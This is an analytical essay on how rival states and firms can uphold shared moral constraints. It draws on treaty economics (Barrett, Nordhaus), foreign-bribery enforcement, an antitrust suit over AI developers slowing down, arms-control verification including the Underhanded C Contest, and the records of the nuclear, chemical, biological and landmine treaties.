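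Great powers meet repeatedly, and like villagers, but unlike the citizens of a large country, they are few and watch one another closely. The economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups seldom act in their common interest, and thought that whether medium-sized groups did so depended on how noticeable each member's actions were. But a fisher who steals a good site has to face the same neighbours the next morning, while a state that expects to conquer its neighbours may not have to face them again.

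A coalition whose rivals are growing faster than it is may also lack the time to develop its rules by trial and error. Alanya's fishers needed more than ten years to do so, and Ostrom warned that outside changes can come too quickly for a group to adapt its rules.

Finally, self-governing users usually live under a state. Alanya's agreement wasn't legally binding, but the fishers left a signed copy with the mayor and the local police each year, and a national law gave cooperatives authority over "local arrangements". The seventh principle requires only that the state leave users free to make rules, and great powers already have that freedom. But they have no state above them to stop the loser of a dispute from coming back with an army.

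Assadi offers Alanya as a model of how competitors could coordinate without a world government, but identifies two obstacles to such coordination among states. First, courts can enforce contracts between businesses, but no equivalent can bind sovereign states. Second, states may be unable to share the facts on which a bargain depends. The United States, for example, might struggle to prove that its nuclear forces could survive a first strike without revealing how to destroy them, whereas a fisher seen at the right site reveals no such secret. Assadi suggests that reliable lie detectors, or cryptographic proofs that reveal one fact and nothing else, could someday reduce this problem.

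Researchers disagree about how far the principles extend beyond small communities. Cox and colleagues cite Fikret Berkes and Oran Young, who doubt that a theory built on local cases can deal with much larger systems. Cox and colleagues think it plausible that fair sharing of costs, participation in making rules, dispute resolution and nested levels of governance would help in larger systems too, but they didn't analyse any and remain uncertain.

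Thessfeld, McGinnis and Cole (2024), from the research centre that Ostrom helped to build, object in *Dangers of Commonism, or Ostrom vs. the Commonizers* to people who cite her in support of common ownership everywhere. She gave a chapter of her book to failed and fragile cases, and often said that there were no panaceas. They also argue that many historical commons were neither equal nor democratic. Most English peasants were unfree into the fourteenth century, and even in villages that held together, a peasant elite sometimes served its own interests while claiming to defend the common good. By the early modern period, an urban oligarchy had taken control of the irrigation systems around Valencia, which Ostrom counted among her successful cases. A system of rules can thus survive for centuries after a few powerful members have taken it over, so a coalition's survival is not enough to show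 that it still enforces its rule fairly.

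## Treaty terms that make joining better than staying out

A country can take a treaty-breaker to the International Court of Justice, but according to a study published by the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, the offender doesn't have to defend itself there, and nobody can make it accept a punishment. A treaty among sovereign states therefore has to be self-enforcing.

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett studied stable treaties, which no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. He found that when many countries share a resource, these treaties do little better than no treaty at all.

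### Why so few countries would sign

The FAO study uses an example from Barrett's earlier work, in which ten identical countries suffer from the same pollution. Each country gains 10 for every unit of pollution that anyone removes. Removing *q* units costs a country *q*²/8, so each extra unit costs more than the last. A country acting alone removes 40 units, because one more would cost it more than 10. Treaty members count the benefits to all members, so each of *k* members removes 40*k* units.

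| Members | Each member earns | Each outsider earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 |
| 9 | 16,600 | 32,600 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – |

If all ten countries joined, each would earn more than five times what it earns without a treaty. But any one of them could leave and earn 32,600, because the other nine would go on cleaning up. Countries keep leaving until only three members remain. A fourth would stay out because it would earn 6,200 outside the treaty and 5,600 inside it. The three members achieve about 12 per cent of the gain that full cooperation would bring.

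The limit depends on what a country loses and saves by leaving. When one of *k* members leaves, it and the remaining members all remove less pollution, so the leaver loses benefits worth 800(*k* − 1). It also saves 200(*k* − 1)(*k* + 1) on its own clean-up. The saving exceeds the loss whenever *k* is above 3, however many countries share the pollution.

Under other assumptions about costs and benefits, a stable treaty can have anything from no members to all of them, but it will attract many members only if full cooperation would gain them very little. Barrett's second model is just as discouraging. In it, countries meet repeatedly and can punish past defections, as long as the punishers wouldn't prefer to renegotiate. When one country out of many defects, it does the others little harm, so they have little reason to punish it severely.

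A moral coalition is in a worse position than the countries in the example. Those countries can punish a leaver only by relaxing their own efforts, which agents with a moral constraint refuse to do. If three members went on removing 160 units each after a fourth had left, the fourth would gain 1,800 rather than 600 by leaving. Even a treaty between two countries would then be unstable.

Such a coalition needs penalties that draw on some other relationship between the parties. The economist William Nordhaus calls these external penalties in *Climate Clubs* (2015). For example, a country that objects to whaling can punish whaling countries by putting a duty on their other exports, without hunting whales itself. Nordhaus cites a review by Barrett, which found that very few treaties on global public goods got countries to do much more than they would have done anyway. The treaties that succeeded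 included external penalties.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including the CFCs then common in refrigerators and spray cans. The original text, published in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), required members to freeze their CFC consumption at the 1986 level, then cut it to 80 per cent of that level from 1993 and 50 per cent from 1998. Several of the treaty's terms changed what a country could expect if it stayed out.

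The treaty could take effect only after at least eleven ratifications, from countries that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption. A government that ratified early therefore would not be bound if too few others followed. Eight ratifications, including Britain's, came on 16 December 1988, about two weeks before the treaty took effect.

In the ten-country example, a threshold of ten would make every country's signature decisive. Each would choose between 20,000 with the treaty and 3,800 without it, so all would sign. But this threshold also lets any one country block the treaty or demand something in return for signing. It works only at the start, because once the treaty is in force, a member can still leave and earn 32,600. A threshold also protects a moral coalition less than an ordinary alliance, since the coalition's members follow their constraint even while they wait for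 others to sign.

Trade limits gave countries a reason to stay in. Within a year, members had to ban imports of the chemicals from non-members. From 1993, a member that exported them to a non-member had to count those exports as its own consumption. A producer outside the treaty lost access to at least two thirds of the world market, and it lost more with each country that joined. Members could still import from a non-member if they had determined that it fully met the treaty's limits and it had submitted data to show this. A coalition whose members believe they may put pressure only on violators could accept this kind of penalty, because it doesn't punish anyone merely for refusing to sign.

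The treaty also made joining less burdensome for poorer countries. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could delay the cuts by ten years, and other members promised to help them get subsidies, credit and substitute technology. Members later added a Multilateral Fund, whose main decisions are in the United Nations handbook on the treaty. Payments like these can win over countries that would lose by joining even if everyone else complied. But paying violators to stop gives others a reason to commit violations or threaten to. The Protocol limited this risk by requiring countries that used the delay to stay below 0.3 kilograms per person.

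Members could also tighten the cuts later by a two-thirds vote, provided the majority accounted for at least half of the members' total consumption. The decision bound even those who had voted against it. The rule could therefore become stricter without a new round of ratifications, although a cautious government might refuse to join for that reason.

Assadi counts the campaign against CFCs as a success for coordination without a world government. It was a fairly easy case because nobody valued CFCs for their own sake, and refrigerator manufacturers that could use another coolant had little reason to resist. The same terms would put much less pressure on a state that wanted to conquer its neighbours.

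### Deposits that a violator forfeits

Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a climate treaty has to enforce both participation and compliance. Trade limits on non-members address participation. To enforce compliance, Assadi describes a proposal by Jon Hovi and colleagues (2012) that countries joining an environmental treaty should place large sums in escrow. A country that broke the treaty would lose its deposit, so nobody would have to persuade it to pay a fine.

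Under the earlier condition for deterrence, a violation that gains 4 and has a 50% chance of detection requires a deposit of at least 8. The members also need to agree on who holds the money and who decides that a violation has occurred. If they make those decisions themselves, they have a motive to convict.

Assadi thinks that deposits could also secure peace treaties. Suppose two countries agree that one of them would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and they divide disputed resources 60 to 40 instead of fighting. The stronger country now has more resources than before and may soon demand the rest. A deposit can prevent this only if it is worth more to that country than the remaining 40 per cent. A country that already plans to make the demand won't pay a deposit unless staying out is worse, so deposits work best with penalties on outsiders.

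### Tariffs in a climate club

Nordhaus modelled a climate club, a treaty that relies on a penalty for outsiders. Each member keeps its domestic carbon price at or above an agreed minimum, and all members charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. The model has 15 regions, each pursuing only its own interests.

In one example, all high-income countries except the United States have joined, and the minimum price is $25 per ton of carbon dioxide. The table gives the American net benefit in billions of dollars a year.

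| Tariff on non-members | United States joins | United States stays out |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2 | 7.0 |
| 4% | 35.5 | −8.6 |

The United States loses 8.2 billion by joining if there is no tariff on outsiders, but gains 44.1 billion if there is one. Most of that gain comes from the 36.7 billion it would make from tariffs on countries still outside, and another 15.6 billion comes from avoiding the tariffs itself. That revenue disappears once every country has joined, but on these figures the tariffs it would face if it left are still enough to keep the United States in.

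The model also removes much of the second-order free-rider problem. A large economy can gain from a small tariff because foreign sellers absorb part of it by lowering their prices. Nordhaus estimates that an extra 1 per cent tariff on Chinese goods would raise American income by 0.1 per cent and lower China's by 0.018 per cent. Members would therefore be willing to punish outsiders, perhaps too willing, because they profit as long as some country stays outside.

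Nordhaus ran the model with four carbon prices and with tariffs from zero to 10 per cent. Without a tariff, no region joined at any price. At $12.50 and $25, a tariff of 3 per cent was enough to capture all the potential gains from cooperation. At $50, it took a tariff of about 5 per cent to capture nearly all of them. At $100, some regions stayed out even at 10 per cent. With medium tariffs, the average global carbon price was lower when the club required $100 than when it required $50, because most regions chose to pay the tariffs rather than join. With so few members, the tariffs applied to little of the non-members' trade.

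A coalition that demands too much may achieve less than one that demands half as much. Moral demands are hard to reduce, though. A carbon price can be adjusted by a dollar, but few would accept a rule that permits half as many murders. A moral coalition could instead phase in the full rule over several years, as the Montreal Protocol did.

Some regions were also much easier to recruit than others. The European Union joined in 83 per cent of the cases with a tariff, India in 53 per cent and South Africa in 45 per cent. The regions that joined generally traded a lot and could cut emissions at low cost. The competitors that matter most to a moral coalition may instead have much to gain from violations and little trade to lose.

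The model's most doubtful assumption is that outsiders don't retaliate with tariffs of their own. If they did, members could lose by punishing outsiders, as in the earlier examples. Barrett (2008) also warns that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. Nordhaus presents the club as an ideal that will never exist in pure form.

### The treaty against foreign bribery

The United States banned its companies from foreign bribery twenty years before their main rivals faced a similar ban. *Towards Truly Global Anticorruption Enforcement* (Kozlov, 2026) says the American law led directly to the OECD convention of 1997. The convention requires its members to outlaw foreign bribery, but it has no tariffs against countries that stay out and takes no deposits from those that join. Its strength is that members can prosecute foreign companies with ties to their territory, as the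 United States did with Siemens, so a company can face a penalty even if its own government does nothing.

The United States has brought more foreign bribery cases than the rest of the world combined. This has let other treaty members, to varying degrees, benefit from enforcement without doing their share of it.

It is hard to tell how much bribery this enforcement prevented. The most direct evidence is still Jensen and Malesky's finding from Vietnam, where bribes by companies from non-member countries offset the fall among members' companies. That finding covers only one country, and prosecutions are only one possible reason for the fall, since members also had to pass new laws. The convention seems to have changed what its members' companies did, but there is no clear evidence that it reduced bribery overall.

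In February 2025, President Trump ordered the United States, the coalition's main enforcer, to pause enforcement of its foreign bribery ban for 180 days. He complained that the ban had made it "very very hard from a practical standpoint to make deals", as the International Bar Association's *Trump’s ‘America First’ stamp on foreign bribery enforcement* reports. He was repeating an old complaint that the ban put American companies at a disadvantage, although their rivals in other OECD countries had by then been under the same rule for decades. The pause ended after 118 days, in June 2025, when the Justice Department issued new guidelines.

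The effects lasted longer than the pause. Prosecutors ended about half of their active investigations, according to Just Security's *A Year Later* (2026), and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which brings civil cases under the same law, brought none in 2025. The Justice Department also missed a meeting of the OECD's working group on bribery in March 2025. *A Year Later* still concludes that it is too early to know whether companies bribe more. Its author criticized the pause from the start and had held a senior American anti-corruption post that the administration later abolished. Some report more requests for bribes. Others point out that prosecutors have five years to bring a case, so companies that bribe now could face charges under the next president. That should restrain companies that plan ahead, but perhaps not those that obey the law only when they expect to be caught soon.

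Prosecutions continued on a smaller scale. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026) describes two guilty pleas that month for conspiring to bribe officials in Latin America, and a judge's decision to uphold a former banker's conviction over a scheme to bribe officials in Ghana. Both guilty pleas concerned schemes that began more than ten years earlier, so they are weak evidence of how the government will treat new bribes. In November, the Justice Department brought its first case under the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act, which targets foreign officials who demand bribes. WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces First Enforcement of the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act* (2026) warns that such cases may also expose the companies that dealt with those officials.

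The new guidelines give priority to bribery that harms identifiable American companies. If taken far enough, this would turn a rule for everyone into a way to target foreign competitors, and other countries could respond in kind. According to a commentary on the legal analysis website Mondaq, European governments may now take more interest in prosecuting American companies.

Europe has taken over some of the enforcement. Britain, France and Switzerland have set up a joint task force of prosecutors. In April 2026, the European Union approved a directive that sets common penalties for corruption and applies to some conduct outside the EU (Anti-Corruption Report, *What to Know About the E.U. Anti-Corruption Directive*). Kozlov (2026), in *Obstacles to Europe’s Emerging Role in Global Anti-Corruption Enforcement*, sees a European commitment to uphold the norm even without the United States. If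 these governments follow through, the coalition will have survived the partial loss of its main enforcer because several members had the power to prosecute the same company. But EU countries still have to write the directive into national law, and the convention doesn't penalise members that rarely prosecute.

### When an agreement among firms looks like a cartel

Companies, unlike states, can sue over a broken contract, but many countries forbid competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell, whatever their reasons. Companies that agree to hold back for moral reasons can look much like a cartel, since in both cases rivals compete less and customers may get less for their money.

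AI developers have already run into this problem. Kaitlyn Huamani's Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a case that four paying users of AI chatbots filed in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026. Six days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling for developers to slow down together for safety. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. The users argue that this amounted to an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable.

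The plaintiffs also cite a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several developers described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work. The signatories were asking governments to help remove that pressure, but the plaintiffs treat the statement as evidence that the companies were already coordinating. The court had not ruled on any of this when Huamani reported the case the next day, and it may have to decide whether public statements of support amount to an agreement.

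The plaintiffs don't object to each company deciding to slow down by itself, but each would then bear the full handicap. They also don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Amodei had foreseen the legal difficulty and wrote that it would help if the American government mediated the companies' discussions "or at least" enabled them. Such permission would protect the companies under American law, but they would need a treaty to restrain developers in other countries, just as General Electric needed one against bribery.

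## What arms control shows about inspection, punishment and withdrawal

Verification, which means checking whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it, can endanger a party that complies. Inspectors who see enough of a military base to confirm that it holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it, so a government may refuse inspection even if it is keeping the rule. Prosecutors who suspect a company of bribery can demand its accounts, but a government that suspects a rival of building forbidden weapons usually has to ask the rival to let inspectors in.

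*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that this danger is the main obstacle to arms control. The world spent about 2.2 per cent of its output on armed forces in 2016, and rivals would save a great deal if they could settle their disputes on the same terms without arming. The usual explanation for why they don't is fear of secret cheating, but a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere. Coe and Vaynman therefore ask why states so rarely do.

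### How much inspection a deal needs, and how much it can bear

In their model, one state watches a rival that could arm in secret. The watcher offers the rival better terms in return for not arming. If the watcher catches the rival cheating, the offer ends and the two fall back on an arms race or a war. When the watcher relies on its own spies and satellites, a deal is possible only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ(*W* − *V*) − *k*

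Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds within one period, τ is the chance that the watcher detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded, and *k* is the cost of the attempt. The rival can expect *W* once armed and *V* if the deal collapses. The two states together save *S* by having a deal, and δ is the weight they give to the next period relative to this one. The left side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

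Suppose, for illustration, that peace is worth 10 units in total, while conflict destroys 2 of those units and leaves each state with 4. A newly armed rival could expect 8. An attempt to arm uses up 0.1 units and succeeds 40 per cent of the time, and the next period counts for 90 per cent as much as this one. The condition becomes 0.72 + 1.08τ ≥ 1.34, so the watcher has to detect at least 57 per cent of the attempts that have not yet succeeded. If its spies and satellites can't detect that many, the rival has to admit inspectors.

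What the inspectors learn may help the watcher in a war. The rival can always shut them out and arm openly. With these figures, that option is good enough that the rival will insist on about 5.5 of the 10 units, leaving the watcher with 4.5. If the inspectors' information would let the watcher get more than 4.5 by attacking, it would rather attack than keep the deal, and a rival that foresees this won't let the inspectors in. A deal with inspections therefore needs enough access to deter the rival from cheating but not so much that the watcher would rather attack, and sometimes no level of access meets both conditions.

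Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspections revealed only whether the rival was arming. With perfect monitoring, each side would learn of cheating at once and could respond as well as it could without a deal. In the meantime, both would save the cost of arming. On this account, a coalition needs a way to check on its rivals without threatening them, but it doesn't need to trust them or share their values.

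Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden weapons matter much less when each side has a hundred. Moral constraints usually forbid an act altogether, so they are harder to verify wherever a few secret violations would bring a lot of power.

### Battleships, palaces and missiles

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships but not armies or aircraft. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could check compliance, and the naval treaties did not provide for inspections. Aircraft were harder to limit because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. Inspections could have helped, since the Allies had used them to monitor German disarmament after the First World War, and France wanted them in any wider agreement. Britain refused. Its stocks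 of war material had run dangerously low, and if inspectors had revealed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", France might have stopped relying on Britain's promise to defend it.

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the premises of his Special Security Office. The palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office that had concealed the weapons programmes also guarded him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took his obstruction as proof that he had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003. A coalition could make the same mistake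 and punish a rival that had already stopped violating the rule.

During the Cold War, negotiations in 1964 to freeze nuclear forces failed, but the similar SALT I talks succeeded a few years later, once satellites could count missiles in their silos. Satellites were not enough to verify the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, because the missiles it banned were small and mobile. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them itself. The two sides settled on narrower inspections, including a sensor outside a missile factory that could detect a banned missile without revealing details of the permitted ones.

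These three arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that doesn't mean the fear of inspection caused 40 per cent of it. Coe and Vaynman chose the cases, and governments can cite spying as an excuse when they just want the weapons. The British and Iraqi evidence is fairly strong because it comes from confidential papers and secretly taped meetings, where officials had less need for excuses. A foreword published by the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, attributes failure more simply to hostile states' refusal to give up weapons they consider essential to their goals. Coe and Vaynman would reply that even a hostile state gains from a deal if the other side can see everything and would respond. This assumes the state would accept some settlement in place of what it could win by force, which an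 agent that values conquest itself might not.

The Iraqi case is the most worrying for a moral coalition. A regime that tortures or enslaves people is likely to do so in the prisons and barracks that keep it in power. Inspectors would have to enter those places, where the regime has most to fear from them, so it would have reason to keep inspectors out even after the abuses had stopped.

### A program that lets fake warheads pass

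A promising way around the trade-off is to build an instrument that reveals only the one fact inspectors need, like the sensor at the missile factory. Suppose two countries agree to dismantle nuclear warheads. The inspectors want to know that each object is a real warhead, but the gamma rays it emits would also reveal something about its design. An instrument could compare those rays with a stored reference inside a sealed box and show only whether they match. Both countries would first read and approve the comparison program.

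The 2015 Underhanded C Contest tested how far such approval can be trusted. Entrants wrote a short comparison program in C that looked correct and usually worked, but could report a match for a fake warhead when the host country wanted it to. The host could then hand over fakes for destruction and keep the real weapons. The contest rewarded programs whose flaw would survive a careful reading and look like an innocent mistake if found.

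The winning program, by the Swedish programmer Linus Åkesson, used the same name for a type of number in two files, but the name meant a 64-bit number in one and a 32-bit number in the other. As a result, one part of the program misread the measurements it received from the other. Each file looked right by itself, and the error appeared only when the computer combined them. Other entrants made the calculation produce the special value C uses for "not a number". Any test of whether that value exceeds a threshold comes out false, so a program that rejects an object only when the difference is too large will accept the object.

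These programs were small, and a reviewer who knew about the contest would have been looking for tricks. In a real instrument, someone could also tamper with the processor, the detector or the compiler, which turns written code into machine instructions. Having each side write its own version helps only partly, because the two sides are tempted to cheat in different ways. The host might want its version to pass fakes, while the inspectors might want theirs to record the warhead's design. Requiring both versions to report a match would stop the host's trick but not the inspectors'. Coe and Vaynman suggest a third party as the monitor, but both sides would then have to trust it and be confident that the other hadn't infiltrated it.

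### Four bans compared

States have banned or restricted four kinds of weapon under treaties with very different arrangements for inspection and punishment.

| Treaty (year in force) | What it bans | Who checks | What happens to violators | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1970) | Nuclear weapons, for all members except five | International inspectors at declared nuclear sites | Referral to the UN Security Council, which may impose sanctions | Nine countries have nuclear weapons, including one former member |
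| Biological Weapons Convention (1975) | All biological weapons | Nobody | Complaint to the Security Council | A large secret Soviet programme |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1997) | All chemical weapons | International inspectors at declared sites and factories | Loss of voting rights; referral to the UN | Members destroyed all declared stocks, but Syria kept some and used them |
| Mine Ban Treaty (1999) | All anti-personnel mines | Members' own reports, and campaigners | Little beyond criticism | Members destroyed over 55 million mines, but five members left |

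### Nuclear weapons: a rule with five exceptions

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is a bargain between unequal parties. According to a United Nations (2026) summary, members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, while the nuclear powers commit to pursuing disarmament. The treaty has 191 parties and recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that the other members don't divert material from civilian nuclear plants to weapons.

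This arrangement fits Coe and Vaynman's theory fairly well. Reactors and enrichment plants are large, few in number and often civilian, so inspectors can examine them without learning many military secrets. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran likewise provided close monitoring of such plants but no monitoring of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Coe and Vaynman think critics who called this a loophole overlooked the reason for it, which is that inspectors at the bases could have identified targets for an air strike, so Iran might never have agreed to admit them.

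Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, although many more could have built them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, since some of those countries relied on American protection instead. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty. North Korea joined, cheated, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Heavy sanctions have not made it disarm. A member may leave on three months' notice, so the treaty deters a determined state only while that state expects to be punished even after leaving.

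Punishment depends on the Security Council, where each of the five recognised nuclear powers has a veto, so the Council is unlikely to punish any of them or their close allies. Governments may also hesitate to act on violations because they want to protect the process of arms control. The foreword from the National Institute for Public Policy makes this complaint about Washington, and adds that it keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The INF Treaty gives this some support, since the United States publicly accused Russia of violating it in 2014 but did not leave until 2019. Leaving allowed the United States to build the same kind of missile. Members of a moral coalition can't threaten to do the same if they refuse to have the weapon at all.

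The other members are not satisfied that the nuclear powers have kept their half of the bargain. New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and up to 18 inspections a year. It was due to expire on 5 February 2021, but the two governments extended it for five years, as CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* recounts. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it.

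New START ended after relations had broken down over Ukraine. The danger of inspection doesn't explain why it ended, because both countries had accepted its inspections for years. Coe and Vaynman's theory is about whether rivals can make a deal, and it is less informative about whether they will still want one fifteen years later.

Members review the NPT every five years, and they met in New York in April and May 2026. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that Russia and China urged the United States to consider Russia's offer to respect the New START limits for one more year. The United States accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test in 2020. The five nuclear powers nevertheless worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft text.

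The conference failed anyway, largely over Iran. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under international inspection. This was the third review conference in a row to end without agreement. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, concludes that members still support the treaty in words but have done little to follow through. The treaty remains in force, and its members will next review it in 2031.

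The NPT exempts its strongest members from its ban on nuclear weapons, so it fails the test of equality that Ripstein finds in Kant. It has still lasted more than half a century, probably because most members would rather have neighbours without nuclear weapons, whatever the great powers do. But every violator can cite the exemption in its own defence, and the exempt members have little reason to hold themselves to their own obligations under the treaty.

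### Chemical weapons: inspectors who could not find everything

The Chemical Weapons Convention applies the same rule to all its members, and almost every country has joined. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watched members destroy more than 70,000 tonnes of declared weapons, and the United States was the last to finish, in July 2023. The inspectors also visit ordinary chemical factories, where companies could make weapons alongside pesticides or plastics.

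A member that suspects another of a violation may demand an inspection of any site at short notice. The inspected state may cover sensitive equipment and restrict where the inspectors go, if it makes a reasonable effort to show its compliance in some other way. This compromise is sensible, but no member requested such an inspection in the first 25 years. Formally accusing a rival strains diplomatic relations, and an inspection that found nothing would strengthen the rival's position, so each member has reason to leave the accusation to someone else. This is second-order free riding, which can affect the detection of violations as well as their punishment.

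Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to bomb the government's forces. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients, but not everything it had. Foreign ships took most of the declared stock away for destruction. International investigators later found the government responsible for another sarin attack, at Khan Shaykhun in 2017, and for several chlorine attacks. Russia then vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate. In 2021 the members of the OPCW, which oversees the convention, suspended Syria's voting rights, but this was unlikely to matter much to a government fighting for its survival. That government fell in December 2024, and the new one promised to help find and destroy any remaining chemical weapons.

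The Chemical Weapons Convention removed most of Syria's stockpile, which Syria could otherwise have used during years of war. However, Syria joined under the threat of bombing, and inspectors could verify the destruction of only the weapons it chose to declare.

### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The Soviet Union, one of the three governments chosen to hold the treaty's official documents, greatly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing in 1972. Much of the work took place in a network of ostensibly civilian institutes called Biopreparat, and the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet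 government blamed tainted meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

Biological weapons are much harder to monitor than battleships, because a dangerous culture fits in a refrigerator and the equipment for growing it is similar to what vaccine makers use. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent years negotiating a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that the inspections would fail to catch cheats and would put military and commercial secrets at risk.

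Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts that states should be unable to make a deal under these conditions. They did sign a treaty banning biological weapons, but it failed to restrain the Soviet Union, one of the two leading powers. The United States had renounced these weapons in 1969, partly because it saw little military use for them, so the treaty required it to give up little. The Soviet Union never used its arsenal against the West and lost the Cold War despite having it. Keeping this constraint turned out to be a small competitive handicap, but nobody could have known that in advance.

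### Mines: members that left when a neighbour became a threat

Of the four treaties, the Mine Ban Treaty most resembles a moral coalition. An anti-personnel mine explodes when a soldier or a child steps on it or touches it, and can do so decades after a war. In the mid-1990s, talks on limiting mines required the consent of every participant, including the countries that used them most. Canada, some other small and medium-sized countries and a network of campaigners decided to write a treaty without the countries that objected. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that 122 governments signed it in Ottawa in December 1997. The treaty bans the mines without exceptions, but the United States, Russia and China never joined.

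The Mine Ban Treaty has no permanent inspection body. Members report on themselves, and campaigners publish an annual review, Landmine Monitor. The treaty also does not restrict ordinary trade with countries that stay out. Even so, 94 countries have finished destroying their landmine stocks, and the number with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024.

Some countries outside the Mine Ban Treaty also changed their behaviour. The United States made no new mines for years, used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and supplied none to others until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024 (Abramson 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*). Russia and Myanmar, also outside the treaty, used mines extensively in their wars (Landmine Monitor 2025). Disapproval seems to have restrained countries outside the treaty mainly when they had little need for mines.

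In 2025, five members bordering Russia decided to leave. Human Rights Watch (2025) lists when they notified the United Nations, and each withdrawal took effect six months later.

| Country | Gave notice | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

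The stated reasons for leaving the landmine treaty were almost entirely about Russia. On 18 March 2025, the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states jointly recommended withdrawal, saying that threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly (Liang, 2025, *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*). Lithuania's foreign minister, Kęstutis Budrys, called Russia the greatest long-term existential threat to Europe and argued that his country needed every available means of defence (The Brussels Times, *Estonia and Lithuania withdraw from landmine treaty*).

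These countries had accepted the handicap for years. Russia was outside the treaty from the start, and Finland and Poland both joined in 2012 knowing this. They later came to see Russia as more dangerous. FOI's *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?*, a study of Finland by Sweden's defence research agency published in November 2026, puts most weight on new assessments of Russian strategy and tactics after the invasion of Ukraine. It also finds that political changes in Finland and the United States played a role, as did Finland's population and economy. The threat alone didn't determine the decision, since Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in the treaty.

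It is unclear how much military advantage the five countries gave up while they were members. At a meeting in Geneva in December 2025, some delegations acknowledged the departing countries' security concerns, while others denied that mines had any military value that could outweigh the harm. But a holder acts on its own estimate of the handicap. Arguably, the five were never holders in the strict sense. If so, a coalition can't easily tell its real holders from members that lose little by following the rule, until a threat makes following it a greater handicap.

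The treaty's terms may have encouraged them to leave early. If a country is at war when its six months' notice ends, it remains bound until the war is over. This clause holds members to the ban when they are most tempted to break it, but it also gives a member that expects a war a reason to leave while it is still at peace. Ukraine didn't leave before its war, and in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. The other members replied that the treaty doesn't allow suspension.

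The remaining members did nothing to punish the five that left. In their final report in Geneva, they expressed "regret" and called the withdrawals a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that the wording was too weak. Anything harsher would have been hard to justify, because the departing countries had followed the treaty's procedure and feared an invasion. The coalition might have done better to reduce their disadvantage, for example by paying for other defences along the border, but it had no arrangement for doing so.

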